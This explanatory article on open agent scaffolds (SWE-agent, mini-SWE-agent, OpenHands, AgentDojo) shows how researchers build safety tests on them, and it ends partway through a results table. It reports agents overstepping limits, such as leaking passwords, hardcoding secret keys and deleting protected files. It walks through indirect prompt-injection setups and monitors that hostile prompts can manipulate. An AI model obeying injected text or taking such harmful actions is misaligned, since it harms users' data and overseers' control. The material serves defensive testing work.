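# Open Agent Scaffolds from Universities in Agent Safety Research

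## What an agent scaffold is and who built the open ones

An agent scaffold is the software that turns a language model into an agent. A language model alone only takes in and produces text. The scaffold adds a prompt that describes the task, tools such as a command line or a web browser, a memory of earlier steps, and a loop that keeps calling the model until the task ends. From 2023 on, university groups, often with companies, published scaffolds that anyone could download and change, which gave agent safety researchers common systems to attack and test.

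*SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on software-engineering agents, calls SWE-agent, OpenHands and several smaller programs "agent scaffolds", while many other papers from 2026 use "harness" for the same thing.

### One turn of the loop

An agent scaffold automates the copying and pasting that a person does when repairing a program with a chatbot. Without a scaffold, the chatbot suggests a command, and the person copies it into a terminal and pastes the error message back into the chat.

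Suppose the job is to make a failing test pass in a small Python project. The scaffold first assembles a prompt. It starts with a system prompt, which lists the available commands and the required reply format, followed by a description of the job and, in some scaffolds, a complete worked example. The model returns text, perhaps a sentence of reasoning about where to start and then a command that runs the test. The command is only text until the scaffold extracts it and, if the format is right, executes it. The test fails again and prints an error, because a function that averages a list divides by zero when the list is empty. The scaffold appends the model's text and this output, called the observation, to the conversation, which becomes the next prompt.

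Over the next few turns, the model might output commands to open the file, edit the function and rerun the test. The loop stops when the model outputs a finishing command or the run hits a limit. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) capped each run at four dollars and submitted whatever edits existed when a run reached that limit. The model has no memory of the run beyond the text it receives, so it loses anything the scaffold trims from the conversation unless the agent looks it up again.

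Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, reduce the procedure to a few lines of pseudocode. A message list starts with the system prompt and the user's request. Each pass sends the list to the model and appends the output; if the output contains a tool call, the program runs the tool and appends the result too. They take their definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

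A trajectory is the full record of one run, including every model output, tool call and observation. Most evidence in agent safety consists of trajectories and the state of the environment after the run. Because a model can output a command that deletes files or sends data away, researchers run safety tests in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container where the agent's actions cannot harm anything outside.

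### Why a safety score belongs to a combination

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark set in simulated offices, represents the system under test as a triple, S = (M, H, E). M is the model, which maps a context to text that may include a request for an action. H is the harness, or scaffold, which determines which actions exist, checks and executes the requests, and formats the results. E is the environment that the actions operate on, such as a file system, a website or a mail account, and it can be real or simulated. An agent is then a model running inside a scaffold and acting on an environment. In the failing-test example, the environment is the project's files and the machine they are on, and the scaffold is everything between that machine and the model.

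Changing any of the three can change the score. For example, a model cannot corrupt a file, whatever text it produces, unless it has a tool for writing files. A full command line lets it do nearly anything the machine allows.

The clearest early numbers measure ability, not safety. Yang and colleagues tested two models on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from Python projects. When the models were given retrieved files and wrote a fix in one go, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of the problems and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31%. Inside SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo did better, solving 12.47% to Claude 3 Opus's 10.46%. This may well be because the group had developed SWE-agent's interface on GPT-4 Turbo. Whatever the reason, which model did better depended on the software around it.

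Safety scores also change with the scaffold. Bisconti and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. They counted a success only when the agent had changed a file into a state they had specified beforehand as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 20.5% in their own minimal scaffold and 24.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.3's rate fell to 3.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but it also did less of the harmless work there, which may partly explain the low rate.

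For this reason they separate capability failures from safety failures. An agent that calls the wrong tool or misreads a file has failed at the task, and the fact that it caused no harm doesn't show that it was cautious. In a safety failure, the agent can operate the environment and uses that ability to bring about a risky state.

Suppose that, in the failing-test example, an attacker has hidden a sentence in the project's documentation instructing any AI tool to upload the project's passwords. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. The researchers run the job 100 times. The agent opens the documentation in 40 runs and uploads the passwords in 10 of them. The attack success rate is 10% across all runs, but 25% across the runs in which the agent met the attack. Exposure is the point in a run at which the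 agent meets the hazard, and a run that fails before exposure provides no evidence about safety.

A person or a program must also decide whether harm occurred. A rule-based checker is a script that decides from the final state of the environment, for example by looking for the passwords on the attacker's server. It catches only the outcomes its author foresaw. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the trajectory and labels it safe or unsafe. It covers more cases but makes its own errors. Yang and colleagues used a model for a related task, sorting failed repair attempts into nine categories, and its labels matched theirs on 87% of a hand-labelled sample.

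Two experimental designs help show which part of the triple produced a result. A component ablation adds or removes one part of a scaffold at a time and keeps the model fixed. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with the complete SWE-agent and 10.3% without the file-editing command. A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold. The SWE-agent experiments were only partly crossed. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo with a plain command line, where it solved 11.0%, but did not test Claude 3 Opus that way, so it is unknown how much Claude 3 Opus gained from SWE-agent's special interface.

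### The open scaffolds and their builders

Most of these systems share a loop that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which was a prompting method, not a software package. In the usual formal picture, an agent at step t has a context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_t) of observations and past actions, and chooses its next action a_t from a set A. *ReAct* enlarged that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. This let the model also output a "thought", which changes nothing in the environment but stays in the context for later steps. The gain was sometimes small. On a fact-checking task, Google's PaLM-540B reached 60.9% with thoughts and 58.9% without. MetaGPT and SWE-agent both later adopted *ReAct*'s cycle of thought, action and observation.

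In 2023 attention went to multi-agent libraries, which provide code for building systems in which several model-driven agents exchange messages and divide work. CAMEL was an early example; CAMEL-AI (2023), the project behind it, dates the first release of its Python library to 21 March 2023. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues) pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses CAMEL's prompting technique in a simulated software company, whose agents design, code and test software by chatting with each other. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) gives its agents similar jobs but has them exchange structured documents instead of chatting. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) supplies general parts from which a developer assembles conversations between models, tools and people, without prescribing a particular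 company or set of roles.

In May 2024, SWE-agent returned to using a single agent and gave it a small set of commands for searching and editing code. OpenHands came out the same year under the name OpenDevin. Initially inspired by Devin, a commercial "AI software engineer" from Cognition, it soon grew into a general platform where an agent can run commands, execute Python and browse the web (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *OpenHands*).

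OpenClaw, the system that later drew the most users, was built outside universities and released in November 2025. It is a personal assistant that works on the user's files, mail and accounts and can install extensions written by strangers. By May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues, it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and over 100 catalogued security vulnerabilities. A university group, HKUDS, responded with a small version called *nanobot* (2026), which launched on 2 February with about 4,000 lines of core code and the label "Research-Ready". According to the software-directory entry *NanoBot*, HKUDS is the Hong Kong University Data Science Laboratory, and OpenClaw has 430,000 lines of code.

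| Scaffold | First paper or release | University builders | Companies and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | October 2022 | Princeton | Google Research |
| CAMEL | March 2023 | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) | none |
| ChatDev | July 2023 | Tsinghua, Sydney, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Modelbest |
| MetaGPT | August 2023 | KAUST, Xiamen, Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen) and others | DeepWisdom |
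| AutoGen | August 2023 | Penn State, Washington, Xidian | Microsoft Research |
| SWE-agent | May 2024 | Princeton | none |
| OpenHands | 2024 | Illinois, Carnegie Mellon, Yale, Berkeley and others | All Hands AI, Alibaba, Contextual AI |
| OpenClaw | November 2025 | none | open-source project outside academia |
| Nanobot | February 2026 | Hong Kong | none |

"University scaffold" is a loose label. It fits CAMEL and SWE-agent, but it fits AutoGen badly because nine of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Microsoft Research and the code sits in Microsoft's repository, although the first author was at Penn State. MetaGPT's corresponding author was at the company DeepWisdom. OpenHands is a mixed case. Its paper reports more than 188 contributors and releases the code under the permissive MIT licence, but Xingyao Wang, who led the project, and Graham Neubig, who advised it, each list both a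 university and the company All Hands AI as affiliations.

Some of these scaffolds reuse parts of others, which matters to anyone who plans to repeat a result in a second scaffold. ChatDev's prompting comes from CAMEL. OpenHands includes file-editing tools from SWE-agent, and one of its agents uses a demonstration from SWE-agent's published trajectories. Testing a finding in both SWE-agent and OpenHands is therefore a weaker check than testing it in two unrelated scaffolds.

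### What researchers lacked before

Before these releases, an academic group that wanted to study agents could write its own loop, as Yao and colleagues did for ReAct. For their question-answering tasks, they designed a small interface to Wikipedia with three actions (search, look up, and finish) and wrote the example trajectories by hand. That was enough for their question, but a group with a different task needed different actions and examples. When two papers' results differed, nobody could easily tell whether the models or the loops were responsible.

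The other option was to test a commercial product from outside. Devin was closed, so outsiders could not read its prompts, remove one of its tools or put another model inside it. Even measuring a commercial product's performance was difficult. When Wu and colleagues compared AutoGen with ChatGPT and its plug-in tools on mathematics problems, they tested ChatGPT on a sample of 120 problems instead of the full test set, because they had to run it by hand and it limited the number of messages per hour.

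Safety researchers need more from a scaffold than most other researchers do. They have to plant an attack at a chosen point, record everything the agent does, and let it do damage without real consequences. In a comparison of twelve agent frameworks by Wang and colleagues, five could run code in a built-in sandbox and only two, AutoGen and OpenHands, included an evaluation framework. Wang and colleagues built OpenHands and chose which features to compare, but sandboxes were clearly scarce at the time.

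Publishing a scaffold's code does not by itself make its results comparable with those of other scaffolds. On HumanEvalFix, a set of small bugs to repair, SWE-agent scored 87.7% on the Python problems and OpenHands scored 79.3%. The SWE-agent run used GPT-4 Turbo and included a worked example, while the OpenHands run used GPT-4o without one, so the eight-point gap could come from the scaffold, the model or the example. Because the code for both is open, a third group can rerun them with the same model and prompt.

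Some of the builders had safety work in mind. Li and colleagues hoped that CAMEL would serve research on AI alignment, among other fields, and used it to generate a "Misalignment" dataset of simulated malicious uses. In the ethics statement of the OpenHands paper, Wang and colleagues hope that researchers worldwide will use the platform for "frontier safety research", and argue that systematic evaluation can find risks before agents go into wide use. The fifteen benchmarks they built into the platform cover programming, web browsing and general assistance, but not safety.

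## Choosing a coding or web scaffold

To test whether an agent does harm in SWE-agent or OpenHands, a researcher has to add the hazard and a way to detect the harm. The difficulty depends on what the agent can do in the scaffold, where its commands run, what the scaffold records, and how easily one part can be changed while the rest stays the same. SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands run real commands on a real machine. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, simulates everything the agent interacts with.

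### SWE-agent

Yang and colleagues found that models used an ordinary Linux command line badly. The standard commands for changing a few lines of a file are awkward and print nothing when they succeed, so the model cannot tell whether an edit worked. The group therefore added a layer called the agent-computer interface between the model and the command line. It determines which commands the model can use, what the model sees after each one, and how much of the earlier conversation goes into the next prompt.

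The interface adds ten commands. `open` shows a file in a window of 100 numbered lines, and `goto`, `scroll_up` and `scroll_down` move the window. `find_file`, `search_file` and `search_dir` look for file names or text. `create` makes a file, `edit` replaces a range of lines, and `submit` ends the run and turns the changes into a patch, a list of every altered line. Ordinary Linux commands still work, so the agent can, for example, delete a file with `rm`.

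SWE-agent gives the model feedback in a fixed format. Suppose the model edits the averaging function from the failing-test example and gets the indentation wrong. SWE-agent applies the edit and runs a linter, a program that finds errors in code without running it. The linter reports an error, so SWE-agent restores the old file and shows the model the error message, the edited code and the original code. If a search finds more than 50 results, the model sees none of them, only a message suggesting a narrower search. If a command prints nothing, the model gets a sentence confirming that the command ran. SWE-agent also shortens every observation before the last five to a single line.

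These details affect performance. On the 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 18.0% to 15.0% without the linter, to 15.0% with the full history in the prompt, and to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files.

These features can also distort a safety test. If an agent reads "never touch this folder" in a file at step 3, the original SWE-agent will have cut that text from the prompt by step 10. If the agent then changes the folder, it may have done so because the warning was gone, which is a different failure from ignoring it. The linter can also reject a harmful edit, which then appears in the trajectory but never reaches the file. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether a rejected attempt counts as harm. Rejected edits are common, occurring in 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark.

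Researchers can change most of this in a configuration file written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The file holds the prompt templates, the paths to the command files, the starting values of variables, and the names of the functions that read the model's output and trim the history. To add a tool, a researcher writes a bash or Python function with a short description, which SWE-agent copies into the prompt. A fake `send_mail` command that only writes to a log would take a few lines of code.

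Newer versions group commands into bundles. The *agent config* documentation for CooperBench, a benchmark for collaborating agents, lists a core bundle, a file-editing bundle and a messaging bundle that adds a `send_message` command. Deleting the messaging line gives the same agent without messages, as a component ablation should.

SWE-agent uses a Docker container as its sandbox and saves the trajectory and the final patch. In the code that *SWE agent DEEP DIVE* walks through, a function called `handle_action` checks whether to block a proposed command before sending it to the container. This check is a natural place to add a monitor, which could read each command before it runs.

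### Mini-SWE-agent

The SWE-bench team, which includes some of SWE-agent's authors, later wrote a much smaller scaffold. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a short guide to the code, the core loop is 100 lines long and the only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. The version described in the guide finds each command by searching the model's text, so it does not need function calling, the structured format in which many model providers return tool requests.

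The package description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, emphasizes that the saved trajectory is identical to the messages sent to the model. A researcher who wants to know what the model had received by step 10 can read the file up to that step. In SWE-agent, this takes some reconstruction because the scaffold shortens older observations.

Each command runs in a fresh process using Python's `subprocess.run`. Changes to files persist, but each command starts in the original directory, even if the previous one changed it. Using separate processes makes it easy to inspect the machine between commands and to isolate the agent, because replacing `subprocess.run` with `docker exec` sends the same commands into a container. Without that replacement, they run on the researcher's own computer, so it should be the first change in any safety test.

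*mini swe agent* argues that a program as small as mini-SWE-agent is a good baseline because it focuses attention on the model instead of the scaffold. It says the program should be "a hackable tool, not a black box". SWE-bench's maintainers also had a practical reason to use it. Their leaderboard had filled up with very different systems, from simple loops to programs that retrieve documents or generate several solutions and review them. All were legitimate ways to fix software, but their differences made the models hard to compare. On the separate Bash Only leaderboard, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent.

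The same reasoning applies to safety. If one model leaks a password and another does not, and both ran in the same short loop, there is little code besides the models that could account for the difference. A researcher can read all of that code in an afternoon and add a monitor as one line before the command runs. But the agent has no browser, mail client or way to ask for approval unless someone writes a program that it can call from the command line.

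### OpenHands

Agents in OpenHands act mainly by writing code: bash commands, Python in a session that keeps its variables, and instructions for a web browser. An agent can also send the user a message, hand a subtask to another agent, or finish. Wang and colleagues chose code because it can express almost any tool, and an agent can write tools it lacks. Safety researchers therefore can't list in advance everything an agent can do. A bash action might list a folder or run a thirty-line script that empties it, so a monitor has to check the code as well as the action's type.

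OpenHands keeps all actions, observations and user messages in one chronological record, the event stream. An agent is a small class whose `step` function turns the current state, including this stream, into the next action. A researcher can test a different prompting or memory method by rewriting only `step`.

#### The container

In the original design, OpenHands starts a Docker container for every session. A server inside the container receives each action, runs it in the command line, the Python session or a Chromium browser, and returns the result. OpenHands can build this container on top of any Docker image, which is a saved copy of a file system with its software, so a researcher can prepare an image that already contains the hazard. OpenHands gives each built image one label computed from its source files and another that shows the version. A paper should report the computed label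 because the version label is reassigned to newer builds.

OpenHands mounts the working directory into the container from outside, so a file the agent deletes there may be the researcher's original. Tests should use a disposable copy of the directory.

#### The browsing agent

The browsing agent works from a text outline of the page, called the accessibility tree, in which every element has an identifier. In Wang and colleagues' example, the page has a button numbered 10 and the model outputs `click("10")`. Other actions fill in fields, open addresses and upload files. The model may output several actions at once when it needs no feedback in between, for example to enter a name and password and press the login button. It can therefore submit a form before seeing how the page reacted to the first entry.

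OpenHands's general agent can delegate web tasks to this browsing agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the general agent solved 15.3% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, by delegating them, almost the same as the 15.5% the browsing agent solved on its own. But in a test of indirect prompt injection, the browsing agent reads the malicious page, while the general agent may receive only a report of it. The researcher therefore needs the records of both agents to see where the attack succeeded.

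The prompts that come with a scaffold are also worth reading. The user's request in the printed example includes an instruction never to ask for confirmation. That is convenient in a benchmark of ability but would spoil a test of whether an agent checks with the user before a risky step.

#### Where to attach a tool or a monitor

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes where researchers can attach their own code to the current version of OpenHands, which followed a complete redesign in 2025. A tool has an action that specifies its inputs, an executor that does the work, and an observation that formats the result for the model. To build a fake payment tool, a researcher writes an executor that records the transfer in a file without sending money. Tools added through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, use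 the same structure, so the agent handles them like built-in ones.

A monitor that only observes the agent can be a callback, a function that OpenHands runs on every new event. Stopping an action also requires a security analyzer and a confirmation policy. The analyzer rates each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and the policy determines whether the agent must wait for a person's approval. If the person refuses, the agent may try something else. The built-in analyzer relies on a language model, and Wang and colleagues warn that its ratings are inconsistent and that hostile prompts can manipulate them. A study of the model's own tendencies should switch these protections off or record every intervention.

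OpenHands keeps a thorough log, saving each event as a separate file that it never overwrites. When a conversation grows too long, a summary replaces the older events in the prompt, but the originals stay in the log with a record of the replacement. Tool results, refusals by the user and scaffold errors have separate event types, which helps to distinguish a crashed run from a cautious one. The logs take up little storage, with a median of 380 kilobytes across 433 SWE-bench conversations.

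Two OpenHands defaults can still spoil an experiment. OpenHands replaces the secrets it manages with a fixed placeholder in tool output. If a researcher registers the bait password as one of these secrets, a later search of the log for that password may find nothing, so the bait belongs in an ordinary file. The more dangerous default is that the current version runs on the local machine, which gives the agent access to real files unless the researcher requests a container.

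OpenHands's automated tests intercept calls to the model and supply prewritten replies, a method safety researchers could copy. A researcher could script a run in which the "model" deletes a protected file and confirm that the rule-based checker detects the deletion, without paying for any model calls.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test bed that uses simulated environments instead of a real machine. The environments are sets of Python objects, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, filled with invented data, and the tools are Python functions that read or change those objects. The first version had 74 tools in four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank.

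Each security test pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. The four environments together have 629 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a current total above 900.

In an AgentDojo test, the user might ask for a summary of the day's appointments while the attacker wants a security code from the inbox. AgentDojo marks the places where an outsider could plausibly write text, such as the body of an email. Every user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which AgentDojo uses to determine which marked places a competent agent will read. It inserts the attack there. This largely ensures that the agent sees the attack, though a weak model may still fail before reaching it. When the run ends, one function compares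 the environment before and after to check whether the user's task succeeded, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote all this by hand because an injected instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model that simulates the tools or scores the result. An earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, used language models for both, which makes it quicker to extend. The objection is strong for prompt injection but weaker for accidents, such as an agent misreading the kind of vague request ToolEmu was designed for, because in those cases the environment contains no hostile text.

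AgentDojo builds an agent from a list of components called a pipeline. Each component has a `query` function that receives the user's instruction, the available tools and the state of the environment. In one example, the pipeline loops through a tool executor, a prompt injection detector and GPT-4o. The executor runs the tool, and the detector checks the output. If the detector finds an attack, it aborts the run; otherwise, the model continues. Removing the detector from the list gives the undefended agent.

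Debenedetti and colleagues used this design to compare defences. The most effective one made the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted data, which reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. This defence cannot help when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, as in 17% of the test cases. Another defence, an attack detector, raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful.

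AgentDojo can also run the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent is capable of it. In the 2024 results, attacks on the model Command R+ succeeded in under 1% of cases, but the model solved only about 25% of the ordinary tasks, so the low attack rate may reflect limited ability rather than resistance to attacks.

Researchers still use the test bed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through all four environments and determined success from the final state and the record of tool calls. However, the original version cleared the agent's memory after each task, so it could not test an injected instruction to wait for a more useful task.

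### Real execution or simulated tools

In AgentDojo, the researcher knows the complete state of the environment before and after each run. Every run starts from identical data, nothing can escape the environment, and a short function checks the result. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 security cases with GPT-4o costs $35, or about six cents each.

However, agents in this kind of simulation can take only the actions its designers foresaw. An agent at the simulated bank can transfer money to the wrong account because someone wrote a transfer function, but it cannot write a script that reads the account data and uploads it somewhere, because there is no command line. The simulation will therefore miss harms that the designers did not foresee.

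Real execution leaves those routes open, and each makes checking harder. A trajectory contains the commands and their output, but a script can change files without printing anything, so the checker has to inspect the machine itself and know where to look. Software versions and live websites can also change between runs. A saved container image prevents this only for what is inside the image.

Simulated tools are usually enough when the harm is one identifiable act, such as a payment to an attacker. Real execution is worth the extra work if the harm is an outcome that an agent could cause in many ways, such as a lost file or an exposed password. A scaffold can also mix the two, for example by giving the agent a real command line and a mail program that delivers nothing. OpenAgentSafety, a safety benchmark built on OpenHands, combines real tools with simulated people.

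| | SWE-agent | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Command line plus ten commands for viewing, searching and editing | Command line only | Command line, Python, browser, added tools, other agents | 74 simulated functions in the first version |
| Isolation | Docker container | None until the researcher switches to a container | Container in the original; optional in the current version | No real system to damage |
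| Logging | Trajectory and final patch; older observations shortened in the prompt | Trajectory identical to the model's input | Every event in a separate file, including summaries and errors | Messages, tool calls and the full state before and after |
| Changing one part | Easy for prompts, commands and history, through the configuration file | Very easy, but there are few parts | Easy for tools and monitors; harder to know what else is active | Very easy for defences; new environments need handwritten tasks and checks |
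| Cost per run (2024 prices) | $1.67 per solved problem, GPT-4 Turbo | No comparable figure; an earlier command-line agent cost $1.46 | $1.72 per coding task and $0.15 per web task, GPT-4o | About $0.06 per security case, GPT-4o |
| Suits questions about | How the interface affects a coding agent | Differences between models | Agents that combine code, web and approval steps | Prompt injection and defences against it |

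The costs are useful only for rough comparison because model prices have changed since 2024 and the tasks differ in length. The SWE-agent figure and the $1.46 for the command-line agent also leave out failed runs, which tend to cost more. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent's successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo had a median cost of $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged $2.52.

### A minimal or a full scaffold

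The main reason to use a minimal scaffold is that it leaves fewer possible explanations for a result. Suppose a model deletes a database in OpenHands. The cause could be the model, the system prompt, a summary that dropped a warning, or a detail lost when one agent passed a subtask to another. Most of these causes do not exist in mini-SWE-agent. Other groups can also repeat the experiment easily because there is little to install and configure.

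But a minimal scaffold is not neutral. In Yang and colleagues' test with a plain command line, GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped by a third, from 11.0% to 7.3%, when the prompt contained no worked example. A minimal scaffold gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models more than others. For example, a model whose training included a lot of command-line work may look better in a plain command line than a model trained on structured tool calls.

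It also leaves out many of the risks people worry about. There is no browser to expose the agent to malicious web pages, and no approval step to show whether the agent would wait for an answer.

A full scaffold can include all of these, which is the argument for using one. Its agents can encounter a hazard on a website, carry it into a program and pass it to another agent. They are closer to the products people use, and a researcher can test the protections around the model as well as the model itself. More capable agents also reach the hazard more often, so fewer runs are wasted.

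Researchers can have trouble knowing what was running in an OpenHands experiment. Wang and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that the original version had more than 140 configuration fields across 15 classes, and that two runs with identical parameters could still diverge subtly. They were explaining why they had replaced that version, so they had a reason to stress its faults, but the numbers are specific and come from the people who maintained it. A safety result from that version is hard to attribute to any one part. Even in the current version, a researcher has to find out which summaries, skills and approval rules are active before interpreting a score.

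The minimal scaffold is the better starting point for testing a claim about models. Testing a claim about how an assistant behaves with a browser and an approval step requires the full scaffold, because a bare command line cannot produce that behaviour.

### An example: does an agent delete files it should not?

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space in a project folder. The folder contains temporary files, which are safe to delete, and the only copy of some experimental results. The project's documentation includes a note to keep the results. A researcher wants to know how often the agent deletes them anyway.

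This question calls for real execution because an agent can destroy the results in many ways. On a real machine it can delete a folder with `rm -r`, remove everything that matches a pattern, move one file over another, or run a script with the wrong path in it. AgentDojo would take the least work, since its workspace has a simulated cloud drive, a deletion tool for it is a short Python function, and the checker only has to confirm that the results are still among the stored objects. But that tool would probably take the name of one file, so the simulation would have no counterpart to an overly broad pattern, which is a plausible cause of this accident.

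SWE-agent offers that, but it may shorten the observation containing the note before the agent starts deleting. Its final patch is also the wrong evidence, because it covers only files under version control, and the results may never have been among them. A different history setting solves the first problem and inspecting the container directly solves the second, but the ten special commands still add nothing to this test.

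Mini-SWE-agent fits better. The researcher builds a container image with the folder inside, switches the scaffold to `docker exec`, and checks after every command whether the results are still there and unchanged. If they disappear, the last command probably removed them, and the trajectory shows what the model had read by then. Exposure begins when the agent first lists or searches the project folder, and the researcher counts only runs that reach that point.

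Two variations make the result easier to interpret. In one, the researcher removes the note to see whether it has any effect. In the other, the user explicitly asks the agent to delete the results, which shows whether it can do so at all. Each version needs several runs, because a single run could easily mislead. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the same 300 problems, the average score was fairly stable, but individual problems often switched between solved and unsolved.

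OpenHands is the right choice if the researcher instead wants to know whether an approval step would save the files. The researcher can reuse the same container image, attach a confirmation policy and count proposed deletions separately from completed ones. The test should run first with the policy off and then with it on, keeping the model and everything else the same. If the agent proposes the deletion equally often in both conditions but completes it only when the policy is off, the approval step prevented the loss without making the model more careful.

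## Building a safety test on an existing scaffold

OpenAgentSafety, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is a set of 356 office tasks that test whether an agent with real tools causes harm. Its builders took most of the infrastructure from earlier projects and wrote the hazards themselves. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya and Wang, 2025) reported results for five models, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2026), covered seven.

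### The borrowed parts

OpenHands supplied the agent, its tools, its container and code for running benchmarks. According to the OpenHands documentation, a benchmark script creates the container, starts the agent and calls `run_controller()`, which manages the run, including any simulated user input, and returns the final state. The documentation advises newcomers to start from the existing benchmark most like their own, so they mainly have to write the tasks and the scoring.

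This choice also means that all the results describe models inside OpenHands, and that every web task went through its text-based browser. The name "OpenHands" doesn't fully identify the scaffold, either. A copy of the OpenHands benchmark repository lists OpenAgentSafety as active but has a warning that the benchmarks are moving to the redesigned version, so a rerun there may use different software from the original experiment.

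The websites came from *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company that Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built to measure how well agents do office work. OpenAgentSafety uses its local copies of GitLab for code, ownCloud for files and Plane for tracking tasks. An agent can publish a confidential document on these copies without anyone outside seeing it, and the researchers can reset everything afterwards. Xu and colleagues spent about 3,000 person-hours creating their benchmark, but much of that went into their own 175 tasks, so reusing the websites saved fewer hours than that.

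One of the websites, OwnCloud, opens with a welcome popup, and Xu and colleagues had already seen the OpenHands agent fail to click the "x" and get stuck. An agent stuck there never reaches the confidential document behind the popup. Combining this browser with this website therefore made some early failures likely before the team wrote any tasks.

The team simulated the colleagues with Sotopia, a platform on which language models play characters with profiles and private goals. In one task, a sales director called Mark wants the agent to delete two departments' lines from a budget spreadsheet. Mark has no clearance for this, and his instructions suggest calling the result a "preview version". GPT-4o plays the colleagues, so replacing it with a more persuasive model would make the test harder even if the tasks stayed the same. Vijayvargiya and Wang admit that the characters sometimes depart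 from their assigned strategy or fail to engage.

The team then added a messaging tool, ChatNPC, which sends a message to one colleague or all of them and returns the replies. In TheAgentCompany, agents had to reach their colleagues through a chat website, RocketChat, and most models did badly on tasks that required it. With ChatNPC, an agent that is poor at browsing can still meet a manipulative colleague. This was a sensible change because the team wanted to test how the agent responds to the colleague, not whether it can operate a chat website.

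### From 80 tasks to 356

The team wrote 80 seed tasks by hand, each with its own rule-based checker. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm:

- compromised computer security
- lost or corrupted data
- privacy breaches
- unsafe code
- financial loss
- malicious content
- legal violations
- harmful decisions

They also vary whether the user, a colleague, or nobody wants the harm. When nobody does, the danger is a detail that the agent may overlook.

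The team then prompted GPT-4o to write three to five new tasks per seed, keeping the same unsafe act but changing the setting, files and dialogue. They checked all 356 tasks by hand and packaged each one as a Docker image containing the files, task description, colleagues' instructions and checker.

Running all the tasks with one model takes 24 to 30 hours on three rented machines without graphics processors. The separate machines matter because parallel runs can corrupt each other's data. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a benchmark with similar websites whose tasks had to run one after another for this reason.

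The expansion more than quadrupled the number of tasks but added proportionally less evidence, because variants of one seed contain the same trap, and a model that falls for one will probably fall for the others. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the hazard in about 215 runs. If these were independent, a 95% confidence interval around its unsafe rate would extend about 7 percentage points either way. If all variants of a seed always had the same outcome, there would be at most 80 independent results, and the interval would extend at least 11 points either way. The actual margin of error is probably between these two. *AURA-Eval* (2026), another agent safety benchmark, accounts for this by calculating its confidence intervals from groups of tasks that share a seed.

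### Scoring a run

Each task's rule-based checker returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. In one task, the user asks for a function that calls an outside service, and the project has a configuration file for passwords and keys. GPT-4o wrote the secret key directly into the code, where anyone with access to the code can read it. A script can catch this by searching the code for the key.

Such scripts are harder to write than they look. Vijayvargiya and Wang report that researchers often have to revise a checker several times, based on what agents do, before it stops missing harm or raising false alarms. A checker also cannot distinguish a refusal from a crash, since both leave the files unharmed and score 0. Harmful writing is also hard to detect. In one task, GPT-4o recommended dismissing an employee and cited her maternity leave as a reason, which a keyword search could easily miss.

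The team therefore added an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, and told it which unsafe behaviour to look for. The judge chooses one of four labels: the agent never reached the hazard, behaved safely, began or agreed to the unsafe act without completing it, or completed it. The last two both count as unsafe, so an agent that agrees to delete a file but fails to find it counts the same as one that deletes it.

The judge is prompted to give only the label, without reasons, so its mistakes are hard to trace. It is also prompted to consider only the behaviour in the description. If an agent causes some other harm that the task's author did not foresee, the judge is supposed to ignore it.

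The judge also determines which runs reached exposure, and the main results are percentages of those runs. A mistake about exposure therefore changes the published rates even when the rule-based checker scores every run correctly.

### What the seven models did

Among runs that reached exposure, the judge's unsafe rates range from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini.

| Model | Failed before exposure | Unsafe, exposed runs (judge) | Unsafe, all runs (judge) | Unsafe, all runs (checker) |
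|---|---|---|---|---|
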